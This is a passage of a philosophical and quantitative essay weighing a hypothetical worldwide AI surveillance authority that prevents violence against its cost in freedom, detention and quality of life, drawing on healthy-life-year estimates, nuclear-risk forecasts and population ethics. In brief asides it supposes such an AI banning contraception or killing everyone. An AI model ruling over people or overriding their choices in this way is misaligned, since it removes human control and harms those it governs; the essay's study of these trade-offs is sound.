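The low estimate for freedom assumes that the share of people satisfied with their freedom falls by 5 percentage points, because most people soon stop noticing the cameras and some feel freer once the gangs have gone. The middle estimate assumes a fall of 20 points and the high estimate 50. The low and middle estimates assume that half of the link between freedom and life ratings is causal, while the high estimate assumes that all of it is.

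The high estimate for income assumes that AI surveillance does as much economic damage as the Stasi's informers did, and the middle estimate assumes half as much. Both use the *World Happiness Report*'s finding on how much life ratings rise with income.

The three detention estimates assume that the authority holds an extra 0.1 per cent, 1 per cent or 1.66 per cent (El Salvador's rate) of the world's people at any time. They also assume that each detainee loses half the value of a year and that four relatives lose a twentieth each. The trauma estimates assume that the authority prevents nine-tenths of trauma. The low estimate uses the rate for conflict zones in general, the high one the rate for Syria, and the middle one is halfway between them.

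On the most favourable assumptions, the relief from trauma would roughly equal everything people lost, so the authority would save lives without lowering the average quality of life. Detainees would still lose far more than anyone else, wherever they lived.

Freedom affects the result more than anything else in the table, but the evidence for it is the weakest. No survey has covered people whose government could never be replaced, and no survey can show whether people who have stopped wanting a vote are worse off without one. Anyone who thinks, like Sen, that being able to choose is part of a good life should add something to all three estimates, including the one that is zero. How much to add is a question about values that more polling would not answer.

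## How to weigh deaths against a lower quality of life

Even if we knew exactly how much AI rule would lower people's quality of life, we would still have to compare that loss with the lives saved. Health services face a similar problem when they choose between a drug that delays a few deaths and an operation that relieves many people's pain. Health economists deal with it by converting both benefits into years of life.

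### Healthy life-years

A healthy life-year is one year lived in full health, and it can be used to measure the loss from both early death and illness. A woman who dies when she would have had another 40 healthy years loses 40 healthy life-years. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main attempt to measure illness and early death worldwide, adds the two kinds of loss together. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* explains that researchers calculate the loss from illness by multiplying the number of people who have a condition by its disability weight. The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

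The weights come from the public, not from doctors. For the study's 2015 edition, researchers drew on surveys of adults in nine countries, including Bangladesh, Peru and Sweden, and on an open internet survey, according to *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015*. They produced weights for 235 health states. The method has three steps:

1. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people and say which of them is healthier.
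2. Statisticians turn the answers into distances. If 95 per cent of respondents choose the same person, the two conditions are far apart, and if only 55 per cent do, they are close together.
3. Some respondents also compare two health programmes, which ties the distances to death. One programme saves 1,000 people from a quickly fatal illness, and the other saves a larger number from a lasting but non-fatal one. If people think that preventing 5,000 cases of the lasting illness does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, its weight is 0.2.

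In the 2013 edition, blindness had a weight of 0.187 and severe depression 0.658.

The third step matters most for the exchange, and it is the least reliable. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* describes a European survey that used both kinds of question. But *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* notes that members of the public give poor-quality answers to the programme questions online, and the Dutch researchers took the link to death from the global study instead. In the third step, people must also add up illnesses across thousands of patients and weigh the total against deaths. Anyone who objects to adding up losses this way has a reason to distrust the weights.

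Some economists count life-satisfaction years instead. One life-satisfaction year is one point on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction, for one person, for one year. This unit can include harms that are not illnesses, such as loneliness or fear of the police. But counting a death requires deciding which point on the scale is no better than being dead. If that point is 0, a man who rates his life at 5.5 and would have lived another 40 years loses 220 life-satisfaction years when he dies. If it is 2, he loses only 140. Setting it at 2 would also mean that saving the average Afghan in 2022, whose rating was about 1.3, made the total worse. Healthy life-years avoid this result, but saving someone who is already ill adds fewer of them.

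### The break-even loss

The break-even loss, *w*, is the average fall in quality of life at which the harm of AI rule cancels the gain from the deaths it prevents. Suppose the authority prevents *D* deaths a year, and each person it saves would otherwise have lost *L* years of life. By preventing injuries and trauma, it saves another *M* healthy years. The gain from a year of AI rule is then *D* × *L* + *M*. If the population is *N* and each person loses a fraction *w* of a healthy year, the harm is *N* × *w*. The two are equal when:

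*w* = (*D* × *L* + *M*) / *N*

Suppose the authority prevents 600,000 deaths a year, each victim would have had 40 years left, and *M* is zero for now. The gain is 24 million healthy years. Divided among 8.2 billion people, that is about 0.3 per cent of a year, or roughly one healthy day per person per year. If the average person loses more than that under AI rule, it does more harm than good on this measure.

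The formula counts all of a survivor's remaining years in the year the authority saves that person. It also assumes survivors are in full health. If their quality of life were 80 per cent, *w* would fall to 0.23 per cent. The formula leaves out any children the survivors go on to have.

### Changing the inputs

The 90 per cent prevention rate is an assumption of the imagined bargain, not a forecast. The evidence from El Salvador suggests that AI rule might prevent between 140,000 and 250,000 murders a year. If it also prevented 220,000 deaths in organised violence, and the people it detained died in custody at the Salvadoran rate, it would save a net 343,000 to 439,000 lives.

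The figure of 40 years fits a man who dies in his early thirties in a country where he could have expected to live into his seventies. The Global Burden of Disease study measures every death against the longest life expectancy that any population could hope for, so it would count about 58 lost years for him. Wars also kill people through hunger and disease. *Global Burden of Armed Violence* (2008), a report by the Geneva Declaration Secretariat, suggested that four people die this way for every one who dies in the fighting. That ratio is probably too high for 2025, when soldiers in Ukraine made up so many of the dead.

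Each row below changes one input and keeps the others at their original values:

| Inputs | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.29% |
| 343,000 to 439,000 deaths prevented | 0.17% to 0.21% |
| 58 years lost per death | 0.42% |
| Four indirect deaths for each war death prevented | 0.72% |
| 25 million healthy years saved by preventing war trauma | 0.60% |

The last row uses the middle estimate of the trauma that ending war would prevent, 0.3 per cent of a healthy year per person. If that estimate is right, preventing trauma would be worth slightly more than preventing the deaths. If violence left three people with lasting physical injuries for every one it killed, and each injured person lost a tenth of their health for 40 years, preventing nine-tenths of those injuries would add about another 0.09 percentage points to *w*.

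The middle estimate of the overall loss in quality of life was 1.8 per cent. This estimate already subtracts the relief from trauma, so it should be compared with the original 0.29 per cent, and it is about six times as large. To offset this loss, the authority would have to prevent 3.7 million deaths a year, more than five times as many as violence now causes. Even with all three of the higher inputs at once, *w* reaches only about 1.4 per cent, compared with a loss of 2.1 per cent before subtracting the relief from trauma. The exchange is a net gain only if the true loss is close to the low estimate of about zero.

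Losses this small are hard to picture for one person, but they add up to an enormous loss for the world. The world lost about 2.8 billion healthy years to illness, injury and early death in 2023, according to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025). Preventing nine-tenths of violent deaths would remove about 1 per cent of that loss. Lowering everyone's quality of life by 1.8 per cent would take away about 148 million healthy years a year. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) describes a Lancet commission's finding that COVID-19 took roughly 500 million healthy years in all. A 1.8 per cent loss under AI rule would therefore do as much harm as the pandemic about every three and a half years.

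### Adding nuclear war

The calculation changes a great deal if the authority would also prevent a nuclear war. In such a war, famine could kill far more people than the explosions. Climate and crop models suggest that if India and Pakistan used 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each, about 127 million people would die directly. Smoke from burning cities would then block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. If countries stopped trading food, about 2 billion people would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year. With 100 much smaller weapons, that number would be about 255 million. A war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion.

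Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a war that kills 2 billion people. That averages 2 million deaths a year, over three times the deaths from murder and war in the original figures. If the authority removed this risk, *w* would rise to about 1.3 per cent. If the yearly chance were 1 per cent, removing it would raise *w* to about 10 per cent, or more than five weeks of healthy life per person per year.

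Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that small yearly risks accumulate. If the risk is a constant 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is nearly 10 per cent, and at 1 per cent a year it is 63 per cent.

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) ran the largest survey of experts on this risk, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. They asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median specialist said 5 per cent, the median superforecaster 1 per cent, and a sample of the American public 10 per cent. Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys, three of which appear below.

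In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, professional forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting that year at 0.35 per cent, according to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. The physicist David Gross puts the risk of nuclear war at about 2 per cent a year, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026). Gross thinks the risk has doubled since the end of the twentieth century because countries have let almost all the major disarmament agreements lapse. *Nuclear weapons problem profile* gives a 20 to 50 per cent chance of nuclear war over the next hundred years, which is about 0.2 to 0.7 per cent a year.

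| Source of the estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts, 1997 | Any use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.68% |
| Security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 0.11% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 0.05% |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.35% |
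| Specialists, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% |
| American public, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.5% |
| David Gross, 2026 | Nuclear war | 2% |

The highest estimates are for any use of nuclear weapons, which might kill thousands of people rather than billions. The break-even loss depends heavily on the death toll. A 0.24 per cent yearly chance of a war that killed exactly 10 million people would raise *w* by only about 0.01 percentage points. The two estimates for a tenth of humanity are closest to the disaster in the calculation. If such a war would kill 2 billion people, *w* would be between 0.8 and 1.4 per cent on those estimates.

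Nobody can check forecasts of nuclear war, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. At three workshops in 2024, experts estimated how likely particular crises were to escalate. For one crisis involving China, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). If that crisis happened once a second, one expert's numbers implied an all-out war after about 11 seconds, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

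The uncertainty is large enough to change the conclusion. If the authority removed a yearly risk of about 0.15 per cent of a war that killed 2 billion people, the gain would equal the middle estimate of the loss in quality of life. A risk of about 0.75 per cent would match the high estimate. Both figures are within the range of published estimates for any nuclear war, but only the first is near the estimates for one that deadly.

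We should also credit AI rule only with removing risk that people could not remove in gentler ways. The median specialist surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that six policies together would halve the risk. One was a secure network through which leaders of nuclear states could talk in a crisis, but the specialists saw only a 15 per cent chance that governments would set it up. An AI limited to disarming missiles might remove much of the remaining risk without any cameras in homes. If so, the cameras could be justified only by the murders they prevent. Even preventing nine-tenths of all murders would justify a loss of only about 0.18 per cent in quality of life, or two-thirds of a day per person per year. If building the authority made nuclear war more likely in the meantime, the additional expected deaths would count against it.

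### A village of a thousand

All these sums treat a healthy year as equally valuable whoever gains or loses it. Imagine a village of 1,000 people where 10 die by violence at 35. The others live to 75, and everyone's quality of life is 0.80, where 1 is full health. Under AI rule nobody dies by violence and everyone lives to 75, but quality of life is 0.79. In healthy life-years, the results are:

| | Present government | AI rule | Change |
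|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 10 | 28 | 59.25 | +31.25 |
| Each of the other 990 | 60 | 59.25 | −0.75 |
| Whole village | 59,680 | 59,250 | −430 |

The village as a whole does worse under AI rule, because the 10 gain 312.5 healthy years in total and the 990 lose 742.5. Any fall in quality of life of more than about 0.004 would have outweighed the gain, and the actual fall was more than twice that.

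But none of the 990 loses more than nine healthy months, spread over a lifetime, while each of the 10 gains more than three decades. If the village kept its old government so that everyone else's days could be very slightly better, the mother of a murdered man might reasonably object that none of them would have lost as much under AI rule as her son did.

One way to take her side is to keep adding up gains and losses but give more weight to people who are worse off. AI rule would be the better choice for the village if each healthy year for the 10 counted about 2.4 times as much as a year for anyone else. For the whole world, assuming the middle estimate of the loss and no nuclear war, each such year would have to count about six times as much. Several philosophers have given more radical answers, which depend on whether small losses to many people add up at all.

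### Whether small losses add up

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the American philosopher John Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needed all of it or five people who each needed a fifth. He saw no general reason to save the five, because each of the six stood to lose only his own life and nobody would suffer five deaths. He would have flipped a coin to give everyone an equal chance.

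On Taurek's view, the villagers' lost months do not add up to something worse than a death, but murders do not add up either. The view therefore removes one of the best arguments for AI rule, that it would save hundreds of thousands of people rather than one. It also conflicts with what most people think about rescues, that a lifeboat crew with time to reach only one of two rocks should go to the one with five people on it.

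T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, tried to avoid this result in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any set of principles that permitted it. People can object only on their own behalf, so they cannot combine their complaints. In his best-known example, a piece of equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician at a television station, and is giving him painful electric shocks. To free him at once, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must free him however many people are watching. But when the choice is between saving one life and saving five, he thinks the extra people can break the tie.

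Like Jones, the 10 villagers lose far more than anyone else. But nine months of healthy life is a more serious loss than 15 minutes of football. Scanlon also left open whether many harms nearly as bad as death, such as total paralysis, might together outweigh one death. His approach clearly favours AI rule only if the authority's cameras are a minor nuisance to most people.

Alastair Norcross thinks that small harms always add up. In "Comparing Harms" (1997), he argued that enough mild headaches would be worse than one early death. Most people would agree that one death is less bad than a very large number of people each losing both legs, and that this is less bad than a much larger number each losing one leg. More steps like these, each to a slightly smaller harm and a much larger number of people, eventually lead to headaches. If each step makes things worse, the headaches must be worse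 than the death.

Norcross also pointed out that a much lower speed limit would save many lives and drivers would lose only some time, but most people don't think governments have to impose one. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, almost twice as many as violence does. The speed limit example is a good reason to doubt that preventing a death is always worth a small sacrifice from everyone. It differs from the village case, though, because most people who risk a crash also benefit from fast roads, while the 10 who die in the village get nothing in return.

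Between Scanlon and Norcross is Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, tries to explain two common judgements. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's principle works roughly like this, as *On Limited Aggregation* sets it out:

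1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off the person would otherwise be.
3. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side.
4. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count, with stronger claims counting for more.

Voorhoeve decides which claims count by asking whether people could permissibly put their own loss ahead of a stranger's life. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count against a death. In a later version, from *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), whether a claim counts depends on whether one could sympathise with a person who put it first.

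It is hard to say whether the villagers' nine months pass this test. Most people think someone is allowed to refuse to give a stranger a kidney, even if the stranger will die and the donor would probably lose much less than nine healthy months. That suggests the villagers' losses should count. If they do, there are enough of them to outweigh the benefits of AI rule unless the 10 get a great deal of extra weight. But giving up a kidney involves surgery, while the villagers would hardly notice the difference on any given day.

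The same difficulty arises with detention. The estimates of lost quality of life assumed that a detainee loses half a healthy year over 12 months in a cell. A villager whose days are all very slightly worse loses three-quarters of a healthy year over a lifetime, but few people would think the villager had the more serious complaint. Someone who adds up only serious losses has to decide whether a loss is serious because of its total size or because of how bad it is while it lasts.

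If losses count only when they are severe while they last, most people's mild dislike of the cameras doesn't count, and the authority's main victims are detainees and their families. On the middle assumptions, detention takes away 0.7 per cent of a healthy year per person. Fewer deaths, on the original figures, and relief from trauma together add about 0.6 per cent, so the gains and losses would nearly balance. They would be equal if the authority detained an extra 0.8 per cent of the world's people, or about 69 million. Ignoring small losses therefore greatly strengthens the case for AI rule only if the authority detains far fewer people than that.

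Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, objects that Voorhoeve's principle leads people to choose in circles. Suppose a government can prevent either one death, the loss of 1,000 legs or the loss of a million fingers. A lost leg is serious enough to count against a death, and there are many more legs, so the government should save the legs rather than prevent the death. A lost finger might be serious enough to count against a leg, so it should save the fingers rather than the legs. But a lost finger is too minor to count against a death, so it should prevent the death rather than save the fingers. Privitera argues that Voorhoeve does not solve the problems this creates. Norcross would avoid the circle by letting every harm count, but this would allow enough headaches to outweigh a death.

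### Before anyone knows who will die

Suppose the villagers have to choose a government when they are young, and nobody can tell who the 10 will be. Under the present government, each has a 1 per cent chance of dying by violence at 35 and can expect 59.68 healthy years on average, compared with 59.25 under AI rule. AI rule gives each villager a 1 per cent chance of gaining 31.25 healthy years, an average gain of 0.31, and a 99 per cent chance of losing 0.75, an average loss of 0.74. If the villagers cared only about expected healthy years, they would all refuse AI rule.

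After 75 years, the villagers know who the 10 victims were. If we compare final outcomes one person at a time, the victims have the strongest complaint, because each lost more than three decades that AI rule would have given them. The strongest complaint anyone could have made about AI rule is a loss of nine months. This method gives the opposite answer to the first because it counts a victim's loss in full, while the first reduces it to one-hundredth to reflect how unlikely it was. The villagers knew from the start that 10 people would suffer that loss.

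Johann Frick defends judging by prospects in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). If a vaccine improves every child's prospects but will kill a few children, and nobody can know which, the government can justify the vaccination to each child in terms of that child's own interests. Someone who judged only by the largest loss anyone ends up with would have to reject the vaccine if it prevented only minor illnesses, and would probably have to forbid most driving too.

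But judging by prospects alone can permit terrible things. Suppose a government could cure a common disease by killing one citizen in a million, chosen by lottery, in a medical experiment. This might improve everyone's chances of a long life. Frick argues that the government must be able to justify every stage of its plan. Once the lottery has picked someone, the scientists can no longer say that the experiment is in that person's interest.

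A similar test would count against preventive detention. When the drone arrives, the authority knows whom it will lock up, and a harmless detainee can object that this is no longer a small risk in return for a benefit. The people whom the detention saves usually never learn who they are. That probably shouldn't make their lives count for less, because preventing a murder saves a life, whether it is done by luck or foresight.

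In real life, people also know something about their own risks. Suppose all the killings happen among 100 villagers who live near a gang's headquarters. Each of them has a 10 per cent chance of dying at 35, so AI rule would give each of them about 2.5 more healthy years on average. The other 900 would lose 0.75 years each. The total is the same as before, but the two groups would no longer agree, even if everyone judged by their own prospects. People in Port-au-Prince and Tokyo differ in roughly this way.

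### What the scale leaves out

Health scales do not measure freedom directly. Disability weights measure how far a condition limits what a person's body and mind can do. *Estimating distributions of health state severity for the global burden of disease* points out that they are not meant to measure the resulting loss of welfare. A healthy woman in a cell has a disability weight of zero unless detention makes her ill, and so does a healthy person who can never vote again. The 1.8 per cent figure includes a loss of freedom only because it draws on life-satisfaction surveys, which may not capture domination.

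Economists could try to value freedom by asking people how many years of life they would give up for it. If someone thought 39 years in a free country were as good as 40 equally healthy years under AI rule, each year under AI rule would be worth 2.5 per cent less to them than a free one. That is more than eight times the break-even loss without nuclear war. But people who have always had elections, or never had them, may not know how the two lives compare. Someone who treats rights as constraints would also object to the question, because in their view no number of extra years for other people could justify detaining an innocent person.

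Others think there is no exact exchange rate between freedom and length of life. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a man thinks a free but dangerous life is neither better nor worse than a safe one under AI rule. If the two were exactly equal, one extra healthy month would make the safe life better than the free one. If he still cannot say that it is better, the two were never equal, and looking for the correct weight is a mistake.

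Martha Nussbaum also rejects simple trades. In her version of the capability approach she developed with Sen, everyone is entitled to a minimum of each of several capabilities, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. These capabilities include living a life of normal length, which the murdered villagers never get to do, and taking part in political choices, which nobody under AI rule can do. Her approach explains why either choice wrongs someone, but it doesn't settle which to make.

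People who refuse to put a number on freedom still have to accept or reject AI rule, and their choice implies a minimum or maximum value for it. If the authority would prevent only today's murders and wars, rejecting it to protect freedom implies that a year of freedom is worth more than about one day of healthy life, which many people would accept. If the authority would also remove a 1 per cent yearly chance of a war that killed 2 billion people, rejecting it implies that a year of freedom is worth more than five weeks of healthy life, which is much harder to claim on behalf of everyone else.

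## What changes when future people are counted

If the authority saves a 35-year-old man from a gang, he may later have a daughter, but her life is not included in the village example or the break-even loss. AI rule would also change who is born in families that violence never touches. If travel required a permit and many young men were in detention, couples would meet at different times or not at all. Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Greaves's *Population axiology* gives the example of choosing between saving young patients and old ones, since only the young might still have children. Preventing murders raises the same issue, because the victims are often young enough to have children.

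### Eight more children

In the village of 1,000, AI rule saved 10 people from dying at 35 but lowered everyone's quality of life from 0.80 to 0.79, and the village lost 430 healthy life-years overall. Now suppose those 10 people have extra children, who each live to 75 under AI rule, with 59.25 healthy life-years. Healthy life-years stand in for well-being here, and a life with none counts as neutral for the person living it.

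Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, give a formula for each of the main views, where *N* is the number of people and *Q* is their average well-being. On the total view, the value of an outcome is *N* × *Q*, so extra people with good lives make it better:

1. Under the present government, the total is 1,000 × 59.68 = 59,680.
2. Under AI rule with no extra births, it is 1,000 × 59.25 = 59,250, which is 430 lower.
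3. Each extra child adds 59.25, and 430 ÷ 59.25 is about 7.3, so it takes eight children to make up the difference.
4. With eight, the total under AI rule is 1,008 × 59.25 = 59,724.

On the average view, only *Q* matters. The average under AI rule stays at 59.25 however many children the survivors have, because each child has the average amount. The figure of 59.25 is less than 59.68.

A critical-level view is a variation on the total view in which a life makes the world better only by the amount it exceeds some critical level, *α*, and makes it worse if it falls below *α*. The formula is *N* × (*Q* − *α*). If *α* is 40, the present government scores 1,000 × 19.68 = 19,680 and AI rule without extra births scores 19,250. The gap is still 430, but each extra child now adds only 19.25. Since 430 ÷ 19.25 is about 22.3, AI rule needs 23 extra births to score higher.

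| View | Present government | AI rule, no extra births | AI rule, 8 extra births | AI rule, 23 extra births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 59,680 | 59,250 | 59,724 | 60,613 |
| Average | 59.68 | 59.25 | 59.25 | 59.25 |
| Critical level of 40 | 19,680 | 19,250 | 19,404 | 19,693 |

Eight extra children is a lot to expect from ten people saved at 35, many of whom are already parents. Also, about four-fifths of homicide victims are men, and if a man dies, a woman who would have had a child with him may have one with someone else. But the survivors' children will have children too. Suppose the ten people saved in each generation have only two extra children among them, and those children and their descendants have just enough children to replace themselves. The village then has two extra births in the first generation, four in the second and eight in the fourth, when AI rule first comes out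 ahead. If the generations are added together, AI rule takes the lead in the seventh.

Worldwide, survivors' children are less likely to make up for the healthy years lost under AI rule. On the middle estimate, people would lose about 148 million healthy years a year, and preventing violent deaths would give back 24 million. Making up the remaining 124 million would take about 2.1 million extra births a year, or 3.5 for every person the authority saved. But that is less than 2 per cent of the roughly 130 million births in the world each year, so a small change in how many children everyone else wanted could matter more than the survivors' families. Nobody knows whether people would want more children, perhaps because streets were safer, or fewer, perhaps because there were cameras in their homes.

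The average view also counts the dead because, as Chappell and colleagues note, such theories apply to everyone who ever lives. If the village had 10,000 ancestors who averaged 25 healthy years each, every newborn would raise the average, and 14 extra births would be enough for the view to favor AI rule. It is hard to believe that the case for AI rule depends on how many healthy years those ancestors had.

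### The repugnant conclusion

On the total view, extra people can make up for a far greater loss than the one in the village. If AI rule cut everyone's quality of life to 0.10, 75 years of life would contain only 7.5 healthy ones. But if the village also grew to 7,958 people, its total would exceed today's 59,680 healthy years, so the total view would count it as better than the village is now. At a quality of 0.01, it would need nearly 80,000 people.

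However large and happy a population is, the total view implies that some much larger population would be better, even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On this view, enough additional people could outweigh any fall in quality of life under AI rule, as long as lives remained worth living. An AI that followed the total view might ban contraception, because a larger population could count as an improvement even if quality of life fell.

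Chappell and colleagues, who defend utilitarianism, reply that crowding the planet is unlikely to be the best way to increase total well-being in practice. They also think people misjudge these cases, because large numbers are hard to imagine and a life barely worth living is still a good thing for the person who has it. Their best defence, though, is an argument of Parfit's that reaches the conclusion without assuming the total view:

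1. In world A, everyone has an excellent life.
2. World A+ contains the same people, just as well off, and an equally large group whose lives are good but slightly worse. Adding those people harms nobody, so A+ is not worse than A.
3. World B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, at a level a little above the average in A+ but below the level in A. B has more well-being than A+ and shares it more equally, so B is better than A+.
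4. B is therefore better than A, although everyone in it is worse off than the people in A.
5. Repeating these steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

Other views avoid the conclusion but have unpleasant implications too. If the only person in the world were in agony, adding a million people in very slightly less agony would be an improvement by the average view, because it would raise the average. With a critical level of 40, the births of the ten murder victims, who had 28 healthy years each, made the village worse. It would also be better to create one person with a miserable life of −10, which scores −50, than six people with 30 healthy years each, which scores −60. Philosophers call this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

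A critical-range view avoids both conclusions by not ranking every pair of outcomes. Suppose the critical level could reasonably be anything from 0 to 40, and one outcome is better than another only if it is better at every level in that range. The present government is then better if there are up to seven extra births under AI rule, and AI rule is better if there are 23 or more. From eight to 22, neither is better, but they are not equally good.

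Greaves describes proofs that no view can satisfy every principle most people find obvious. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) add in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that this conclusion is a problem for every moral theory that gives some weight to welfare, not just utilitarianism. So someone who refuses AI rule because it would make lives worse still needs a view about extra lives.

### If nobody is left

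Future people also matter to how bad a nuclear war or an engineered plague would be. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because extinction would also prevent every later life. Torres (2025) disagrees in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, arguing that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On the total view, extinction could mean the loss of an astronomical number of lives. Torres cites an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital people.

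On the total view, making extinction slightly less likely does not necessarily justify AI rule, even with numbers this large. If AI rule lasted as long as humanity, all those future people would live under it too. Suppose each of them lost 1.8 per cent of a healthy year every year and got back 0.3 per cent through fewer violent deaths. If their quality of life would otherwise have been 0.80, they would lose about 1.9 per cent of the value of their lives.

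To make up for that, AI rule would have to lower the chance of an early extinction by about 1.9 percentage points, whether humanity would otherwise last a thousand years or a billion. Any chance that the AI itself killed everyone would count against that reduction. If AI rule ended after a century, a far smaller reduction would be enough.

### Only people who exist anyway

Many people would say that the extra children should not count. *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome 1996) starts from the intuition that adding people has no value unless it benefits people already living. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed it as being in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so the survivors' extra children make no difference, however many there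 are. AI rule is then worse, because the existing villagers lose 430 healthy years in total.

Broome found a problem with treating extra people as neutral, which Greaves illustrates. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a well-being of 5, or the same child with a well-being of 100. If having the child is exactly as good as having no child in both cases, then the two lives must be equally good, which is absurd.

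The person-affecting view also leaves out most of the future. Greaves imagines two possible worlds, one full of people in bliss and the other full of people in hell. Nobody exists in both worlds, so on this view neither is better. The choice between AI rule and human government would be similar after a century or two, because the two futures would have almost nobody in common.

### Born under the authority

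A child comes from one particular egg and sperm, so if the parents had conceived even a moment later, they would probably have had a different child. Parfit asked how many people could truly say they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. AI rule would affect when couples meet and conceive at least as much as railways did.

A woman born in the eightieth year of AI rule might live her whole life under cameras and never vote, yet be healthy and glad to be alive. If people had rejected AI rule, she would never have existed, so it is hard to see how its founders made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, M. A. Roberts describes several ways to respond.

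David Boonin accepts that a choice is not wrong if it is worse for nobody. On his view, future generations' lack of freedom would be no objection to setting up AI rule, though harm to people alive at the time would still be one. Parfit concluded instead that an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person. The total and average views both allow this, because they compare how well people live, whoever those people are. On either view, if a free population and a watched one would be the same size, the one with better lives is the better outcome.

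Other philosophers look for a wrong that the founders do to the woman herself. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child would not otherwise exist and has a life worth living, but the sale is outrageous. One explanation is that everyone has a right not to be born into slavery. People might similarly have a right not to be born under a ruler they can never remove. Parfit doubted that such a right counts for much if the person would happily have given it up to exist. Enslaved parents would also seem to violate the right not to be born into slavery by having a child, although they have done nothing wrong.

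An account based on exploitation avoids condemning parents who have children under AI rule. Its supporters object to people who unfairly use a future person for their own benefit, as the couple who sell their child do. The founders of AI rule would wrong later generations in this way if they gave up other people's freedom to make themselves safer.

Elizabeth Harman argues that causing someone pain or disease harms them even if they would not otherwise exist. Her argument would cover trauma suffered in the authority's cells, but it applies less well to the loss of a vote. Roberts questions the reasoning about chances. Before the founding, the woman's chance of being born was tiny with or without AI rule, so AI rule did not give her a better chance of existing. If she had been born under a free government, which was equally unlikely, she would have been better off.

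But the non-identity problem applies only to the decision to set up AI rule. If the authority detains the woman when she is 30, she already exists, and she is worse off than if it had left her alone. She can also complain each year that the authority could let people vote and doesn't.

### When suffering counts for more

Some people think relieving misery is more important than making happy people happier or creating more happy people. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes several versions of this idea. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more if the person who gets it is worse off. Others believe no amount of happiness can make up for torture. In Epicurean and many Buddhist traditions, happiness is the absence of suffering, so pleasure is good only because it relieves discomfort and craving.

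For people who hold these views, the main question is whether AI rule would prevent more suffering than it caused. On the middle estimates, less trauma from war would add 0.3 per cent of a healthy year per person, but detention would take away 0.7 per cent, including the harm to families. AI rule would therefore cause more than twice as much suffering as it prevented, even if nobody minded the cameras. The two amounts would be equal if the authority detained about 35 million extra people instead of 82 million. On the low estimates, AI rule would prevent several times as much suffering as it caused.

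These figures understate the worst suffering, because disability weights stop at 1, which represents a state as bad as death. A year of torture therefore counts as at most one lost year of healthy life. Many people think some conditions are worse than death. In one study that Sotala and Gloor cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients thought this about being incontinent, relying on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed.

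A few extreme cases could therefore decide whether to accept AI rule. Suppose the gang in the village tortures two of its ten victims before killing them, while guards under AI rule torture one detainee. Someone who thinks nothing can outweigh torture would choose AI rule, and everyone else's slightly worse days would make no difference. If the guards tortured three people, the same person would reject AI rule. To judge the exchange for the whole world, they would have to compare torture in wars, by gangs and in today's prisons with torture in the authority's cells.

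Most people think it is wrong to create a child who will live in constant agony, but not wrong to decide against having a happy child. Philosophers call this the asymmetry, and they find it hard to justify. If a child's misery is a reason not to create the child, a child's happiness ought to be a reason to create one. Roberts answers that a miserable child exists and suffers a loss, whereas a happy child who is never created does not exist to suffer one.

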